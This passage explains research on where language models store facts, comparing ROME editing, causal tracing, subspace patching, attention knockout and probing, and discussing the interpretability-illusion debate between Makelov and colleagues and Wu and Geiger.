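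*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* offers another explanation. If the model has to process a name through several layers before it can answer, an edit to one of those layers may succeed even if the fact is stored elsewhere. The paper does not test this with edits. If the explanation were right, edits for each fact should also work better at some layers than others, but ROME's rewrite scores were high at almost every layer of GPT-J.

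### Activating a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain in more detail how an intervention can succeed in a layer that normally plays no part. They studied subspace patching, which copies only one direction of an activation from one prompt to another, leaving the rest unchanged. For a direction $v$ of length 1, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

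$$x_B' = x_B + (v^\top x_A - v^\top x_B)\,v$$

Imagine an MLP activation with two numbers. The first differs between landmarks, but the next matrix multiplies it by zero. The second would make "Rome" more likely, but it is normally zero. The Eiffel Tower gives $(-1, 0)$ and the Colosseum gives $(1, 0)$, so the layer contributes nothing to either answer.

Patching from the Colosseum into the Eiffel Tower along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives $(0, 1)$. The second number is now 1, which moves the model's output towards "Rome". The patch has used a difference in the first number to change the second, which makes it look as though the diagonal direction stores the city. Replacing the whole activation would give $(1, 0)$ and have no effect.

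This can happen in real MLPs because the activation before $W$ typically has four times as many numbers as the residual stream, so $W$ must ignore most of its directions. Makelov and colleagues changed the city GPT-2 XL gave for a landmark by patching the activation along a single direction. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that $W$ ignores, and patching the whole activation changed the answer very little.

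A ROME edit has the same two ingredients. The row $C^{-1}k_*$ detects the Space Needle, and the column $\Lambda$ pushes the output towards "Paris". The edit can work even if the original layer never connected them. Makelov and colleagues showed that a generalised form of subspace patching closely matches ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. When they removed the part of the patch's direction that $W$ maps to zero, rewrite scores fell below 0.001. The match is best in layers later than those ROME normally edits, so it explains why edits succeed in unexpected layers better than it explains why they succeed near layer 17.

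They think the illusion is inferring that the edited layer must have stored the fact. They don't consider the edits themselves spurious, since an edit is supposed to change the model.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. Makelov and colleagues accept that a layer might contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel out, but they think this is unlikely to be common, partly because, in a task about repeating names, they could find such directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

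Hase and colleagues' results show that an edit's success is weak evidence of where tracing would place the fact, whoever is right about patching. Wang and Veitch found something similar for truthfulness. They optimised edits to 24 randomly chosen attention heads, one at a time, and editing any one of five of these heads worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model. None of those five heads had scored highly when probed for truthfulness.

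### Different questions, different depths

Hase and colleagues argue that tracing and editing measure different things, not that tracing is wrong. Tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact during a run, while editing shows where a change to the weights would best alter the answer. If so, editing results are not evidence for or against a trace, which undermines Meng and colleagues' use of their sweep to support their tracing results.

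The same reasoning extends to the other methods in this table. The depths are rough because they come from different models and facts:

| Method | What the researcher changes | Typical depth | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locking the name's vectors | Stops further processing of the name | 14% in Llama 3.1 8B, 22% in Qwen3 8B | From here on, the name needs no further processing for this answer |
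| Causal tracing | Restores one clean vector after corrupting the name | 31% in GPT-2 XL | This vector does most to bring back the answer |
| ROME | Rewrites one MLP matrix | 38% in GPT-2 XL, for paraphrases | A new association written here generalises best |
| Attention knockout | Stops the final token from reading the name | Middle to upper layers | The final token takes information from the name around here |
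| Probing | Nothing | About 75% in Llama and Qwen models | This probe reads the attribute best here |

None of these results identifies the weights that originally stored the fact. Tracing comes closest when researchers restore or freeze MLP outputs separately, but even then it shows only which outputs help recover the answer.

### Early sufficiency and late probing

The largest gap in the table is between locking and probing, and both results come from the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers could stop processing the name after layer 5 on average and still get the right answer, but the probes Ravfogel and colleagues trained on Wikidata facts did best around layer 24 of 32.

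Both results can be correct because the probe and the model use the name's vector differently. A linear probe has to extract the answer from the vector in one step. After the vector is locked, the model can still work out the answer at later tokens, so the locked vector may only need to identify the person.

In a normal run, the name's own vector also keeps changing after layer 5. Later layers may add more attributes or rewrite existing ones in a form closer to the output words, and either would improve the probe's score. But the model can answer correctly without these changes, as it did when the name's vector was locked at layer 5. Under that lock, a probe at layer 24 would score no higher than one at layer 5, because both would read the same vector.

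Some of the late information may also arrive after the model has finished reading the name. GPT-J seemed to finish after layer 17 when recalling a person's sport. ROME edits to other facts still worked at layer 21 of that model, so later attention can read a strong enough signal from the name even when this isn't normally necessary. Researchers could test whether the late peak in Llama matters in ordinary use by removing the decoded attribute from the name's vector at layer 24 and checking whether the answer changes.
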